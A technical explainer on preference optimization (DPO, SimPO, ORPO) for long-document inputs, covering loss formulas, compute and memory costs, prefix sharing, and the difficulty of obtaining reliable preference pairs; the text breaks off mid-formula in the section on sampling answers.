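# Preference optimization on long inputs: what it costs and how short-context preference pairs can substitute

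## How preference optimization works, and what changes when the input is long

Preference optimization is a family of methods for training a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example contains an instruction and two answers, one of which a person or an automatic check rated better. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Developers apply these methods late in training, after a model has learned general language from a large body of text, to make its answers more helpful, more accurate or less harmful.

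Most of this work has used short prompts. The same methods apply when the instruction concerns a contract, a codebase or a stack of reports, but each update then requires running the whole document through the model to compare two short answers. Reliable comparisons are also harder to get. Since 2024, several research groups have tried taking the comparisons from short excerpts and applying the result to the full text.

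### Tokens, probabilities and preference pairs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take at once, input and answer together. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Long products of numbers below one become tiny, so the methods use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

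$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, $x$ the input, $y$ the answer, $|y|$ the number of tokens in the answer, $y_i$ its $i$-th token and $y_{<i}$ the tokens before it. An answer whose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36 and a log-probability of about −1.02. All logarithms here are natural.

Researchers call the model being trained the policy and write it as $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ denotes its adjustable parameters. A preference pair consists of two answers to the same input, the chosen answer $y_w$ (w for "winning") and the rejected answer $y_l$ (l for "losing").

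Turning a pair into a training signal takes some rule that links scores to choices. The usual one is a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every answer has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and the probability that $y_w$ wins depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

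The difference inside the brackets is the margin. A margin of 0 gives the chosen answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A margin of 2 gives it an 88% chance, whether the rewards are 3 and 1 or 103 and 101. The training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all pairs, so it falls as the margins grow.

### The losses of DPO, SimPO and ORPO

The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two stages. Developers first fit a separate reward model to the pairs. They then train the policy to earn high reward, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting away from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. The policy that solves the second stage has a known form: it is the starting model's distribution, reweighted by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and divided by a normalising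 sum $Z(x)$. Solving that expression for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\Delta(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad \Delta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\Delta(x,y)$ is the log-ratio of policy to reference model, which measures how much more probable the answer has become since training began. $Z(x)$ runs over every possible answer and is far too expensive to compute. But it depends only on the input, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same input. What remains is the loss of DPO (direct preference optimization):

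$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\Delta(x,y_w) - \Delta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)$$

For example, suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the log-ratio of policy to reference model is +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one. The chosen answer is then about 7.4 times as probable as it was before training, and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable. The rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.5) \approx -\log 0.622 \approx 0.47$. Before the first update, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$.

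Each gradient update raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$. The weight on each pair is $\sigma$ of the negative margin, which is 0.5 at the start and 0.38 in the example, so pairs that the policy already ranks correctly count for less. Rafailov and colleagues report that removing this weight can cause the model to degenerate.

DPO constrains only the difference between the two log-ratios. Values of −1 and −6 would give the same loss of 0.47, although both answers have then become less probable. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, measured a related gap: after DPO training, the policy gave the chosen answer the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. Their own method uses that average directly as the reward and drops the reference model:

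$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Dividing by length matters because a longer answer's probability is the product of more factors below one, so it tends to be lower. The constant $\gamma$ is a target margin. With $\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ and per-token averages of −0.4 and −0.9, the rewards are −0.8 and −1.8, the margin is 1, and the loss is still 0.69, the same as for a coin toss. The loss falls below that only when the margin exceeds $\gamma$. Meng and colleagues found that a target margin of 0.5 to 1.5, with $\beta$ set at 2.0 to 2.5, generally worked well. Their method beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, but that benchmark tests open-ended chat questions, so the result is little evidence of how the method performs on documents.

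ORPO, short for odds ratio preference optimization, starts from a different worry. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, trained a small model on chosen answers alone and saw the log-probability of the rejected answers climb alongside. Plain imitation (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) has no term that pushes a bad answer down. So they kept the imitation loss and added a penalty with a small weight $\lambda$, between 0.1 and 0.25 in their main runs:

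$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{P_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{1 - P_\theta(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{P_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{1 - P_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w)$ is the negative log-likelihood of the chosen answer. $P/(1-P)$ is the odds of an answer, and the logarithm of the odds serves as the reward.

Published versions of this formula define $P_\theta$ differently. The original ORPO paper defines $\log P_\theta(y \mid x)$ as the average log-probability per token, so that $P_\theta = \exp\big(\tfrac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big)$. Meng and colleagues use the same definition, as does *RainbowPO* (2024), which compares such losses. *SoLoPO* (Sun, Liao and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a method for long inputs that builds on all three losses, lists ORPO's reward with the full probability $\pi_\theta(y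 \mid x)$ in the odds instead.

Averaging makes a large difference. For a 200-token answer in which every token has probability 0.9, averaging gives a $P$ of 0.9 and odds of 9. Without averaging, $P$ is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the denominator of the odds, $1 - P$, is almost exactly 1. The log-odds are then almost equal to the summed log-probability, which has the length bias that SimPO removes by dividing by length. The entry in the *SoLoPO* table may be shorthand, but ORPO implementations should average.

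Of the three methods, only DPO needs a reference model, which means keeping a second copy of the weights during training. Hong and colleagues count four forward passes per preference pair for DPO and two for ORPO.

### What a long document adds

These formulas stay the same when $x$ is long. The sums run only over the tokens of the answer, but each term depends on all of $x$, so most of the computation goes into processing $x$.

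Most current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer computes a vector for every token, and a mechanism called attention mixes each token's vector with those of the tokens before it. The model therefore has to compute vectors for the entire document, layer by layer, before it can assign a probability to the first answer token. Training adjusts the same parameters that produced the document's vectors, so the exact gradient of the loss has to be computed back from the answer's few tokens through the vectors of every document token that influenced them.

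Suppose the answer has 200 tokens and the document has 100,000. The model processes 100,200 tokens, but the loss is computed on only 200 of them, or 0.2%. A preference pair has two answers, which doubles both token counts. DPO also runs the document and each answer through a frozen reference model, bringing the total to roughly 400,000 processed tokens. If a 1,000-token excerpt could replace the document, one in six processed tokens would belong to an answer. The time and memory required depend on the hardware and software.

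The imbalance can also affect what a model learns. *LOGO* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) attributes a weakness of ordinary next-token training to it. When the loss includes the document's tokens as well as the answer's, 100,000 terms reward the model for predicting the document and only 200 for answering well, so the answer terms have little influence on training. Preference losses, and any fine-tuning that leaves the input out of the loss, avoid this problem because they score only the answers. But a preference loss still gives a single number per pair, which doesn't indicate which passage in the document should have decided between the answers.

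### How well models use long inputs

A context window is a limit on what a model accepts. How much of that input the model puts to good use is a matter for testing, and five tests recur in the work on long-input preference training:

- *LongBench*, from Bai, Lv and colleagues (2023), combines 21 datasets in English and Chinese, covering question answering, summarization, learning from examples, code completion and synthetic tasks, with English inputs of 6,711 words on average.
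- *LongBench v2*, from Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024), has 503 hard multiple-choice questions on inputs of 8,000 to 2 million words.
- *RULER*, from Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), generates synthetic tasks at any chosen length: retrieving planted facts, tracing chains of variables, counting frequent words, and answering questions whose source paragraphs sit among unrelated ones.
- NIAH-Plus, which Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2024), in *LongAgent*, built from the older "needle in a haystack" test, hides one or more relevant documents among distracting ones and swaps the names in the answers for fictional ones, so that a model cannot answer from memory.
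- *∞Bench* (2024) was the first broad test with inputs averaging more than 100,000 tokens, in English and Chinese.

RULER gave early evidence that models often handle less text well than their claimed context windows suggest. It tested 17 models, all now old, with claimed windows of at least 32,000 tokens. It measured the longest input on which each model scored at least as well as Llama 2 7B, a small earlier model, did on 4,000 tokens. Only half met this threshold at 32,000 tokens, although nearly all were almost perfect at finding a single planted fact.

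The more recent *LongBench Pro* (2026) tested 46 models on 1,500 naturally occurring inputs of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. It found that a model's effective context length is still typically shorter than its claimed length. It also found that optimizing a model for long inputs improved its comprehension of them more than adding parameters did. The paper appeared in January 2026, so it does not cover the strongest models of late 2026.

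Most experiments on preference training have used small open models, in which the gap is wide. Sun and colleagues ran RULER's question-answering tasks at several lengths and scored answers out of 100 by their word overlap with the correct answer. The relevant paragraphs are always present, so the longer versions mainly add distractors, or passages irrelevant to the question.

| Model, before any preference training on long inputs | 4K tokens | 32K tokens |
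|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 53.9 | 34.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 65.7 | 55.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 58.3 | 35.6 |
| Llama3.1-70B-Instruct | 72.1 | 23.2 |

The 8-billion-parameter Llama has a window of 128,000 tokens, so an input of 32,000 is well within its limit. The sharp drop in the 70-billion-parameter version's score is harder to interpret. Hsieh and colleagues rank Llama 3.1 among the best open models on RULER as a whole, so some of the drop may come from the prompt or the scoring.

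In the same experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 29.3% on *LongBench v2*, a four-option multiple-choice test on which guessing would yield 25%. OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model that reasons at length before it answers, had already scored 57.7%, 4 points above the human baseline. Sun and colleagues also cite earlier studies' finding that models effectively use only 10–20% of their input capacity, a figure best taken as describing open models from around 2024.

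Extra text also weakens the comparison between responses that preference optimization depends on. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on inputs of 1,000 tokens and used the resulting model to compute margins. They then took preference pairs sampled on inputs of 4,000 tokens, padded the inputs with irrelevant text, and counted how often the margin stayed the same or shrank. It did so for 81% of the pairs at 8,000 tokens and 94% at 32,000. The set-up favours this outcome because the scoring model had trained only on very short inputs. The sample also looks small, since the published percentages are all whole multiples of 1/103. Still, the effect is large and mostly grows with length.

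Researchers disagree about where the failure occurs. Tang and colleagues found that the attention components that pick out relevant tokens performed about equally well across models, while the completeness of the models' answers varied a great deal. This suggests that the models find the right passage but fail to use it. Hsieh and colleagues saw both kinds of failure in Yi-34B, which has a 200,000-token window. On long inputs, it often gave incomplete answers and failed to locate the relevant information precisely. As inputs grew, several models also relied on memorised knowledge or copied from the input. Where the failure occurs matters for training because, if finding the passage is the main difficulty, practice on short excerpts that already contain it should help less than practice in ignoring distractors.

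Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LongPO*, point to the late stage of training as the cause, because it uses short inputs almost exclusively. They cite Meta's Llama 3.1 models, for which long examples made up only 0.1% of the data at that stage, a choice meant to protect performance on short inputs. They also note that the 128,000-token version of GPT-4 scored below the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B on *∞Bench*, despite being much stronger on short tasks. This comparison cannot isolate the cause, since the two models differ in nearly every other way, but it does show that skill on short inputs does not necessarily carry over to long ones. People can seldom supply the missing long examples, because judging answers about very long documents is slow and unreliable.

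## Where the compute and memory go in a long-input update

The time and memory a long-input update takes depend on how many times a model runs over each sequence and how the time and memory for each run grow with sequence length.

### Counting the passes

A forward pass runs the model over a sequence and produces the log-probability of the answer. A backward pass then goes through the same layers in reverse and computes the gradient, which the optimizer uses to update each weight. For every matrix multiplication in the forward pass, the backward pass performs two of the same size, one for the gradient of the weights and one for the gradient of the layer's inputs, so it takes about twice as much compute.

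A DPO update processes two sequences, the document with the chosen answer and the document with the rejected answer. The policy runs forward and backward over both. The reference model runs only forward over them because its weights never change. The table counts one forward pass over one full sequence as one unit of work.

| Work per preference pair | DPO | SimPO and ORPO |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, forward, both answers | 2 | 2 |
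| Policy, backward, both answers | 4 | 4 |
| Reference model, forward, both answers | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 6 |

ORPO has no reference model, so it needs half as many forward passes as DPO, by Hong and colleagues' count. Its imitation term adds no pass because it reuses the log-probability of the chosen answer. ORPO still needs as many backward passes as DPO, so dropping the reference model saves only a quarter of the compute.

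### Compute that grows with length and with its square

Each transformer layer multiplies every token's vector by fixed weight matrices, which takes the same amount of compute per token however long the text is. The layer also runs attention, in which each token has a query, a key and a value vector. It compares a token's query with the keys of all the tokens before it, and the results determine how much of each value to mix in. Each additional token has more predecessors to compare with, so the total compute for attention grows with the square of the text's length.

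Qwen2.5-7B is a convenient example because many of the experiments on long-input preference training use it. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2024) lists 28 layers, each with 28 attention heads that share 4 sets of keys and values. *Reviser* (2026), a paper on text-editing models, reports that each token vector has 3,584 numbers, the feed-forward block in each layer widens to 18,944, and the vocabulary table has 152,064 entries. The tokenizer has only 151,643 regular tokens and a few control tokens. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) attributes a similar gap in the preceding generation to enlarging the table for distributed training.

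These dimensions fix the number of weights. In each layer, the query and output matrices have 12.8 million weights apiece, the key and value matrices 1.8 million apiece, and the three feed-forward matrices 67.9 million apiece. That makes 233 million per layer and 6.53 billion over 28 layers. The output layer, which turns the final vector into a score for every vocabulary entry, adds 0.54 billion, for a total of 7.07 billion. (The input table has another 0.54 billion, but the model only looks entries up in it.)

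Each weight costs one multiplication and one addition per token. In attention, a token with $t$ predecessors needs about $4td$ operations per layer, half for comparing its query with the keys and half for mixing the values. Summed over the sequence, a forward pass takes

$$C(n) \approx 2Nn + 2Ldn^2$$

operations, where $n$ is the number of tokens in the document and answer together, $N$ the 7.07 billion weights, $L$ the number of layers and $d$ the width of the token vectors. The table gives the results in trillions of operations, with 1K standing for 1,024 tokens.

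| Sequence length | Weights, one forward pass | Attention, one forward pass | Attention's share | DPO update | SimPO or ORPO update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1K | 14.5 | 0.2 | 1% | 118 | 88 |
| 8K | 116 | 13.5 | 10% | 1,034 | 776 |
| 32K | 463 | 216 | 32% | 5,431 | 4,073 |
| 128K | 1,853 | 3,448 | 65% | 42,412 | 31,809 |

The two parts are equal when $n = N/(Ld)$, or about 70,000 tokens. If the output layer runs only on the answer, $N$ excludes its weights and the crossover falls to about 65,000 tokens. Below 8K tokens, compute is nearly proportional to length. An update at 128K tokens takes 361 times as much compute as one at 1K, although the text is only 128 times as long.

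This is a count of arithmetic, so it gives proportions better than running times. Attention implementations differ in speed, and some do extra arithmetic in the backward pass to save memory. The count also assumes that the implementation skips the half of the comparison table in which tokens would look at later tokens, which the model does not allow.

### What has to stay in memory

A graphics processor (GPU) holds two kinds of data during training, and the size of the first doesn't depend on input length. In *Arctic Long Sequence Training*, Bekman, Rajbhandari and colleagues (2025) count 18 bytes per parameter in a typical set-up for the weights in 16-bit and 32-bit form, their gradients, and the running averages that the optimizer keeps. For the 7.6 billion parameters of Qwen2.5-7B, this comes to 137 GB. DPO's reference model needs only its 16-bit weights, which add 15 GB. The H100, the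 Nvidia GPU in many of these experiments, has 80 GB, so even on short texts developers spread the data over several GPUs or move part of it to the computer's ordinary memory.

The second kind is activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs again. They grow in proportion to length. Attention's table of comparisons would grow with the square of the length if it were stored whole, and at 128K it would take 962 GB for a single layer. Current attention programs work through the table in small blocks and never store all of it, so attention doesn't dominate the memory at long lengths, although it does dominate the compute.

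By a rough count, each layer of Qwen2.5-7B stores about 98,000 numbers per token, three quarters of them from the feed-forward block. In 16-bit form, that is 5.5 MB per token over all 28 layers. Activation checkpointing, the usual remedy, stores only the vector that enters each layer and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. This cuts storage to 0.2 MB per token but adds one forward pass per sequence. In the units above, the compute for a DPO update rises from 8 to 10, and for a SimPO or ORPO update from 6 to 8.

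At every position, the model produces an output score for each of the 152,064 vocabulary entries, then turns these scores into probabilities. In 32-bit form, the scores take 0.6 MB of memory per position, three times as much as the checkpoints of all 28 layers together.

| Sequence length | All activations | Checkpoints only | Output scores at all positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1K | 5.6 GB | 0.2 GB | 0.6 GB |
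| 8K | 45 GB | 1.6 GB | 5.0 GB |
| 32K | 180 GB | 6.6 GB | 19.9 GB |
| 128K | 722 GB | 26.3 GB | 79.7 GB |

These figures are lower bounds for one answer. While the backward pass works on a layer, it needs that layer's full activations, which take about as much memory as all the checkpoints. Bekman and colleagues also found that computing the loss requires two copies of the output scores. With an ordinary Hugging Face set-up, they could not train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on sequences longer than 32K tokens, even on a machine with eight H100s.

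### Why the second answer doubles the peak

Most DPO implementations batch two sequences together, the document with the chosen answer and the document with the rejected answer. They run both forward, compute the loss from the difference, and then run a single backward pass, so the activations and output scores for both sequences are in memory when that pass begins. At 32K tokens with checkpointing, this takes about 53 GB, compared with 26.5 GB for one sequence. Nearly all of the extra memory holds a second copy of the activations and output scores for the same document.

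*TeleBoost* (2026), a report on post-training for video generators, proposes separate backward passes for the two answers. The gradient of the DPO loss has a form that allows this:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\eta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \eta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x), \qquad \eta = \beta\,\sigma(-m)$$

where $m$ is the margin. The two answers interact only through the number $\eta$. Once the program knows it, it can run the chosen answer forward and backward, discard the activations, and do the same for the rejected answer. The gradients add up to the same total. The peak then depends on the longer of the two sequences, where before it depended on their sum. The same trick works for SimPO and ORPO, with a different formula for the weight.

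The report describes this as free of computational overhead, but that is true only of the backward passes. Because $\eta$ depends on the policy's log-probabilities for both answers, the program has to compute these first, without storing activations. This adds two forward passes, raising DPO's total from 8 units to 10. A better order adds only one pass, for a total of 9 units. The program scores the rejected answer without storing activations, then runs the chosen answer forward as usual, which gives it both log-probabilities. It then runs the backward pass for the chosen answer and processes the rejected one again, this time storing activations. A program could avoid any extra pass by keeping both sets of forward activations until the end, but it would lose most of the memory saving.

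*TeleBoost* gives no memory measurements for the technique, and its models generate video, so the memory savings for language models have to be calculated. The technique should almost exactly halve the part of memory that grows with length. Compute stays the same or rises slightly, and each individual sequence must still fit in memory.

### Storing the reference scores in advance

The reference model is frozen, so its log-probability for a given answer to a given input doesn't change during training. A developer can compute the log-probabilities of both answers in each pair once, save them with the data, and unload the reference model before training starts. For 100,000 pairs, the saved numbers take up less than a megabyte.

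Scoring every pair with the reference model before training frees the full 15 GB of memory that the reference weights would otherwise occupy during training. The compute saved depends on how many times training repeats the data. Scoring takes 2 units per pair and is done once, while each update takes 6. A single pass through the data therefore takes 8 units per pair either way, but three passes take 20 units instead of 24, a saving of 17%.

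The reference model's scores can be computed in advance only if the preference pairs exist before training. Some methods sample new answers from the policy as it improves, and the reference model has to score each of these during training. Every method still needs the policy's passes over the document, which account for at least three quarters of the compute.

### Scoring only the answer

A preference loss scores only the answer, so the output layer only has to process the answer's vectors and the document's last vector, which predicts the answer's first token. For a 200-token answer, the scores then take 0.12 GB at any document length. Processing every vector at 128K tokens would take 79.7 GB, almost all of an H100's memory.

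Ordinary next-token training cannot skip the document's positions, so Bekman and colleagues computed the scores and the loss in small pieces, discarding each piece before starting the next. In one example, this lowered peak memory by 28%. On eight H100s, it raised the longest trainable sequence for the 8-billion-parameter Llama from 32K to 160K tokens. Skipping the document's positions in a preference loss should save at least as much memory, because the model never computes most of the scores.

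The saving in compute is small because the output layer accounts for about 7% of a forward pass at 8K tokens and under 3% at 128K. The document still has to pass through all 28 layers below the output layer.

### Splitting one sequence across GPUs

A sequence that does not fit on one GPU can be split across several, each holding a slice of the text. This is called sequence parallelism or context parallelism. The weight multiplications treat every token separately, so the GPUs can do them without communicating. Attention requires communication, because a token in the last slice needs the keys and values from all the earlier slices.

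Bekman and colleagues used a scheme called Ulysses, in which each GPU starts with a slice of the sequence for all the attention heads. Just before attention, the GPUs exchange data so that each one holds the whole sequence for a few heads. Each GPU computes attention for its own heads, then a second exchange restores the slices for the rest of the layer. The result is the same as on one GPU, and in a test at 32K the training loss matched the baseline almost exactly.

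They measured how far each addition extended the longest trainable sequence of the 8-billion-parameter Llama on one machine with eight H100s:

| Set-up | Longest sequence | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with checkpointing | 32K | 17 s |
| Output scores in pieces | 160K | 2 min 3 s |
| Also one sequence split across the GPUs | 1.1 million | 9 min 24 s |
| Also feed-forward blocks in pieces, and checkpoints in ordinary memory | 3.7 million | 1 h 47 min 35 s |

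In the lower two rows, all eight GPUs work on a single sequence, so a step covers one training example.

The approach requires the number of query heads to be divisible by the number of GPUs that share a sequence. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads, which is not divisible by eight, so the usual eight-GPU machine would have to work as two groups of four. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the checkpoints filled the 1.9 TB of system memory in each machine while the GPUs still had room.

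Splitting a sequence over more GPUs makes an update faster, but the developer still pays for about the same number of GPU-hours. Bekman and colleagues needed 16 minutes 50 seconds for one next-token training step on a 500,000-token text with a single H100. With checkpointing, a DPO update takes 2.5 times as much compute as such a step (10 units versus 4), so on the same text it would take that GPU roughly 40 minutes.

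### Processing the document once for both answers

The largest saving comes from computing the vectors of the document's tokens once for both answers. Ordinary training computes them twice, once with the chosen answer and once with the rejected one, even though they are identical in both cases because attention never draws on later tokens.

*Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing* (Wang and Hegde, 2024) avoids processing the document twice by placing it in one sequence with the chosen and rejected answers. The method changes the attention mask so that the rejected answer cannot attend to the chosen one, and numbers positions as if each answer started directly after the document. Each answer then gets the same log-probability as it would in its own sequence.

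For a document of $p$ tokens and two answers of $c$ tokens each, the ideal speedup for the weight multiplications is the ratio of the token counts:

$$\frac{2(p+c)}{p+2c}$$

This ratio is 1.33 for a 1,000-token prompt with 1,000-token answers, and 1.996 for a 100,000-token document with 200-token answers. For attention, the ratio is $2(p+c)^2 / \big(2(p+c)^2 - p^2\big)$, which is 1.992 for the long document. Both ratios approach 2 but never exceed it, so the method helps most with long documents and short answers.

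Wang and Hegde timed DPO on much shorter texts, using eight H100s and six datasets with median lengths of 186 to 1,160 tokens. Sharing the prompt made training 1.07 to 1.47 times as fast as ordinary training with FlashAttention-3, a highly optimized attention program. When both set-ups also packed several examples into each sequence, the range was 1.17 to 1.57. Fixed overheads are part of the reason these speedups fall below the ideal. On one summarization dataset, prompts were about 11 times as long as answers, which would allow a speedup of about 1.85, but the texts were so short that the speedup was only 1.12, or 1.35 with packing.

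The attention program also accounts for part of the shortfall. FlashAttention-3 does not easily support the altered attention rule, so Wang and Hegde used FlexAttention, which is more flexible but slower. In tests of the attention operation alone, sharing the prompt made up for the slower program only when the prompt was at least eight times as long as an answer. A prompt containing a long document easily exceeds that ratio. But attention was a small part of the work in their experiments and is the larger part at 128K, so the measured speedups can't be assumed to hold at that length.

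Memory and compute also depend on how the program represents the altered attention rule. Bekman and colleagues calculate that an explicit table of which tokens may attend to which would take 29 GiB for 125,000 tokens. FlexAttention instead computes the rule from a short function and skips whole blocks that the rule excludes.

Besides a correct forward pass, training needs the document's vectors to receive gradients from both answers, because those vectors affect both. In *Prefix Grouper*, Liu, Yue and colleagues (2025) proved that processing the shared text once leaves the total gradient unchanged. They worked on a form of reinforcement learning that compares a group of answers to the same prompt. With $G$ answers and a long prompt, compute falls towards $1/G$ of its former level, so for a preference pair it falls towards half. They tested groups of 2 to 16 answers with prompts of 4,096 to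 16,384 tokens, and both compute and memory were lower in every case.

Most newer work on sharing a prompt also concerns reinforcement learning, where the gains are bigger because each prompt has a large group of answers. *DualKV* (2026) introduces a specialised attention program for this. With 32 answers per prompt and a context of 8K, it made the policy update of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 1.63 to 2.09 times as fast. It also works with a sequence split across GPUs, which the developers tested at 64K on a 31-billion-parameter model. The document's last token predicts the first token of every answer, but in a split sequence its vector is on one GPU while the answers may be on others, so the program has to share that vector among the GPUs.

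Putting the document and both answers in one computation has a cost of its own: the document's activations stay in memory until the backward pass reaches them. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixFlow*, separate the stages:

1. The model runs forward over the document once and keeps its keys and values.
2. Each answer runs forward and backward separately. It reads the stored keys and values, and the program adds up the gradients that flow back to them.
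3. The model runs backward over the document once, using the summed gradients.

The third step gives the right result because the backward pass is linear once the forward pass is fixed, so running it on a sum of gradients gives the same answer as running it on each gradient and adding the results. During the second step, the program can move the document's remaining activations to ordinary memory.

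With two answers per prompt, the longest sequence that Li and colleagues could train rose from 17,920 tokens to 29,696, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama on eight 96 GB GPUs. The ratio of 1.66 is more informative than the lengths, because their baseline stores many activations that full checkpointing would discard. With two answers, their method could be slower than the baseline when the prompt made up a small part of the sequence, because the fixed overhead was spread over only two answers. The large speedups came with more answers per prompt. With 16 answers and prompts making up about 95% of each sequence, the policy update was 6.1 times as fast and the whole training step 1.9 times as fast.

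This arrangement also removes the drawback of separate backward passes for a preference pair. Finding $\eta$ in advance normally requires another run over the whole document, but if the document's keys and values are already in memory, it requires only a run over a 200-token answer.

### What remains after the savings

Sharing the document combines well with stored reference scores. For a long document and short answers, the number of units per DPO update falls as follows:

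| Set-up | Without checkpointing | With checkpointing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 8 | 10 |
| Reference scores stored in advance | 6 | 8 |
| Document processed once for both answers | 4 | 5 |
| Both savings | 3 | 4 |

The stored scores appear here as free, although computing them takes one or two units per pair before training begins.

With prefix sharing, full-length training processes the document once for both responses, so each update makes one long pass with gradients. Sun and colleagues' method also makes one such pass, but they compare its run time with that of a baseline that makes two. A baseline with prefix sharing would be harder to beat.

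Three units at 128K still take about 15,900 trillion operations for Qwen2.5-7B. An ordinary DPO update on a 1K excerpt, with none of these savings, takes 118 trillion, less than a hundredth as much. At 8K, three units take only 3.3 times as much compute as the excerpt update, so the compute saved by using excerpts depends heavily on document length.

None of these techniques makes reliable preference pairs on long documents any easier to obtain.

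## Making preference pairs from short excerpts

A preference pair needs two different answers and a reliable judgment of which one is better. Both are hard to get when the instruction concerns a whole book.

### Judging answers about a long document

A 128K-token document contains nearly 100,000 English words. At 250 words a minute, a person needs about six and a half hours to read it, so labelling pairs on 5,000 such documents would take almost 33,000 hours of reading. An annotator who searches the text instead may miss the passage needed to choose between the answers.

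Developers often replace the annotator with a judge, a language model that reads the instruction, the document and both answers, then picks one of the answers. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark that tests judges on inputs of up to 128K tokens. They took questions with known answers from existing long-document datasets, had several models answer them, and ranked the models' answers with automatic metrics.

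A detailed test covered four judges, two general models and two fine-tuned for judging. Below 1K tokens, most did well, and the best was right almost every time on questions about a single document. At 4K tokens, all four fell below 50%, the score expected from guessing. At 128K, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0% on one of the two tasks.

Weak comprehension alone can't explain a score of 0%, since guesses would be right half the time. Judges in the study often didn't follow the required output format on long inputs, so many of the failures were probably unusable verdicts. Some of the benchmark's labels may also be wrong, since the labels for summaries, for example, depend on word overlap with a reference text.

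Newer judges do much better. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested recent models on pairs from the same benchmark. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on 216 pairs.

| Judge | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 83.1 | 84.7 | 72.9 | 80.5 | 88.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 79.7 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 73.2 | 66.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72.9 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 58.5 | 55.6 |
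| Jev 1.14 | 78.0 | 66.1 | 66.7 | 61.0 | 77.8 |
| Kev-4B | 78.0 | 59.3 | 56.2 | 56.1 | 44.4 |

Jev and Kev-4B are decision models, which return a probability for each option without generating text. The last column covers only nine pairs, too few to mean much. Up to 32K, GPT-5.6's accuracy does not decline steadily, while the cheaper judges lose 14 to 22 points. *General Decision Models* (2026) also found that accuracy fell with input length for Jev and two large generative models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3. All three made the least use of evidence in the middle of the input.

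A strong judge can therefore label pairs at these lengths, but about one in five of its verdicts disagrees with the benchmark, and it has to process the whole document for each verdict.

Judging is far easier with a known correct answer, because the judge only has to compare short texts. Subramanian gave the decision models a reference answer on JudgeBench, a test of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Kev-4B's score rose from 66.6% to 88.0%, and 11 of the 14 models scored above 90%. This works only where a question has a single checkable answer. On tasks that required following precise instructions, the reference lowered Kev-4B's score from 45% to 28%.

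### Sampling answers from the whole document

Many methods for making preference pairs sample dozens of answers per question to get both good and bad ones. A simple program reprocesses the document for each answer. A better one processes it once and caches the keys and values, but every generated token still attends to the whole document. For Qwen2.5-7B on a 128K-token input, this attention takes about 53 billion operations per generated token, on top of 14 billion for the weights. On a 1.1K-token input, the attention takes 0.4 billion.

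Answers also tend to get worse as inputs get longer. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on inputs of 32K and 128K tokens. Most models made up answers about things absent from the documents more often at 128K. The rate rose from 42% to 54% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 3% to 12% for GLM 4.5 Air.

If correct answers become rare, fewer questions yield a pair at all. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$. The chance that 32 independent samples contain at least one correct and one incorrect answer is

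$$1 - p^{32} - (1-p)^{32}$$

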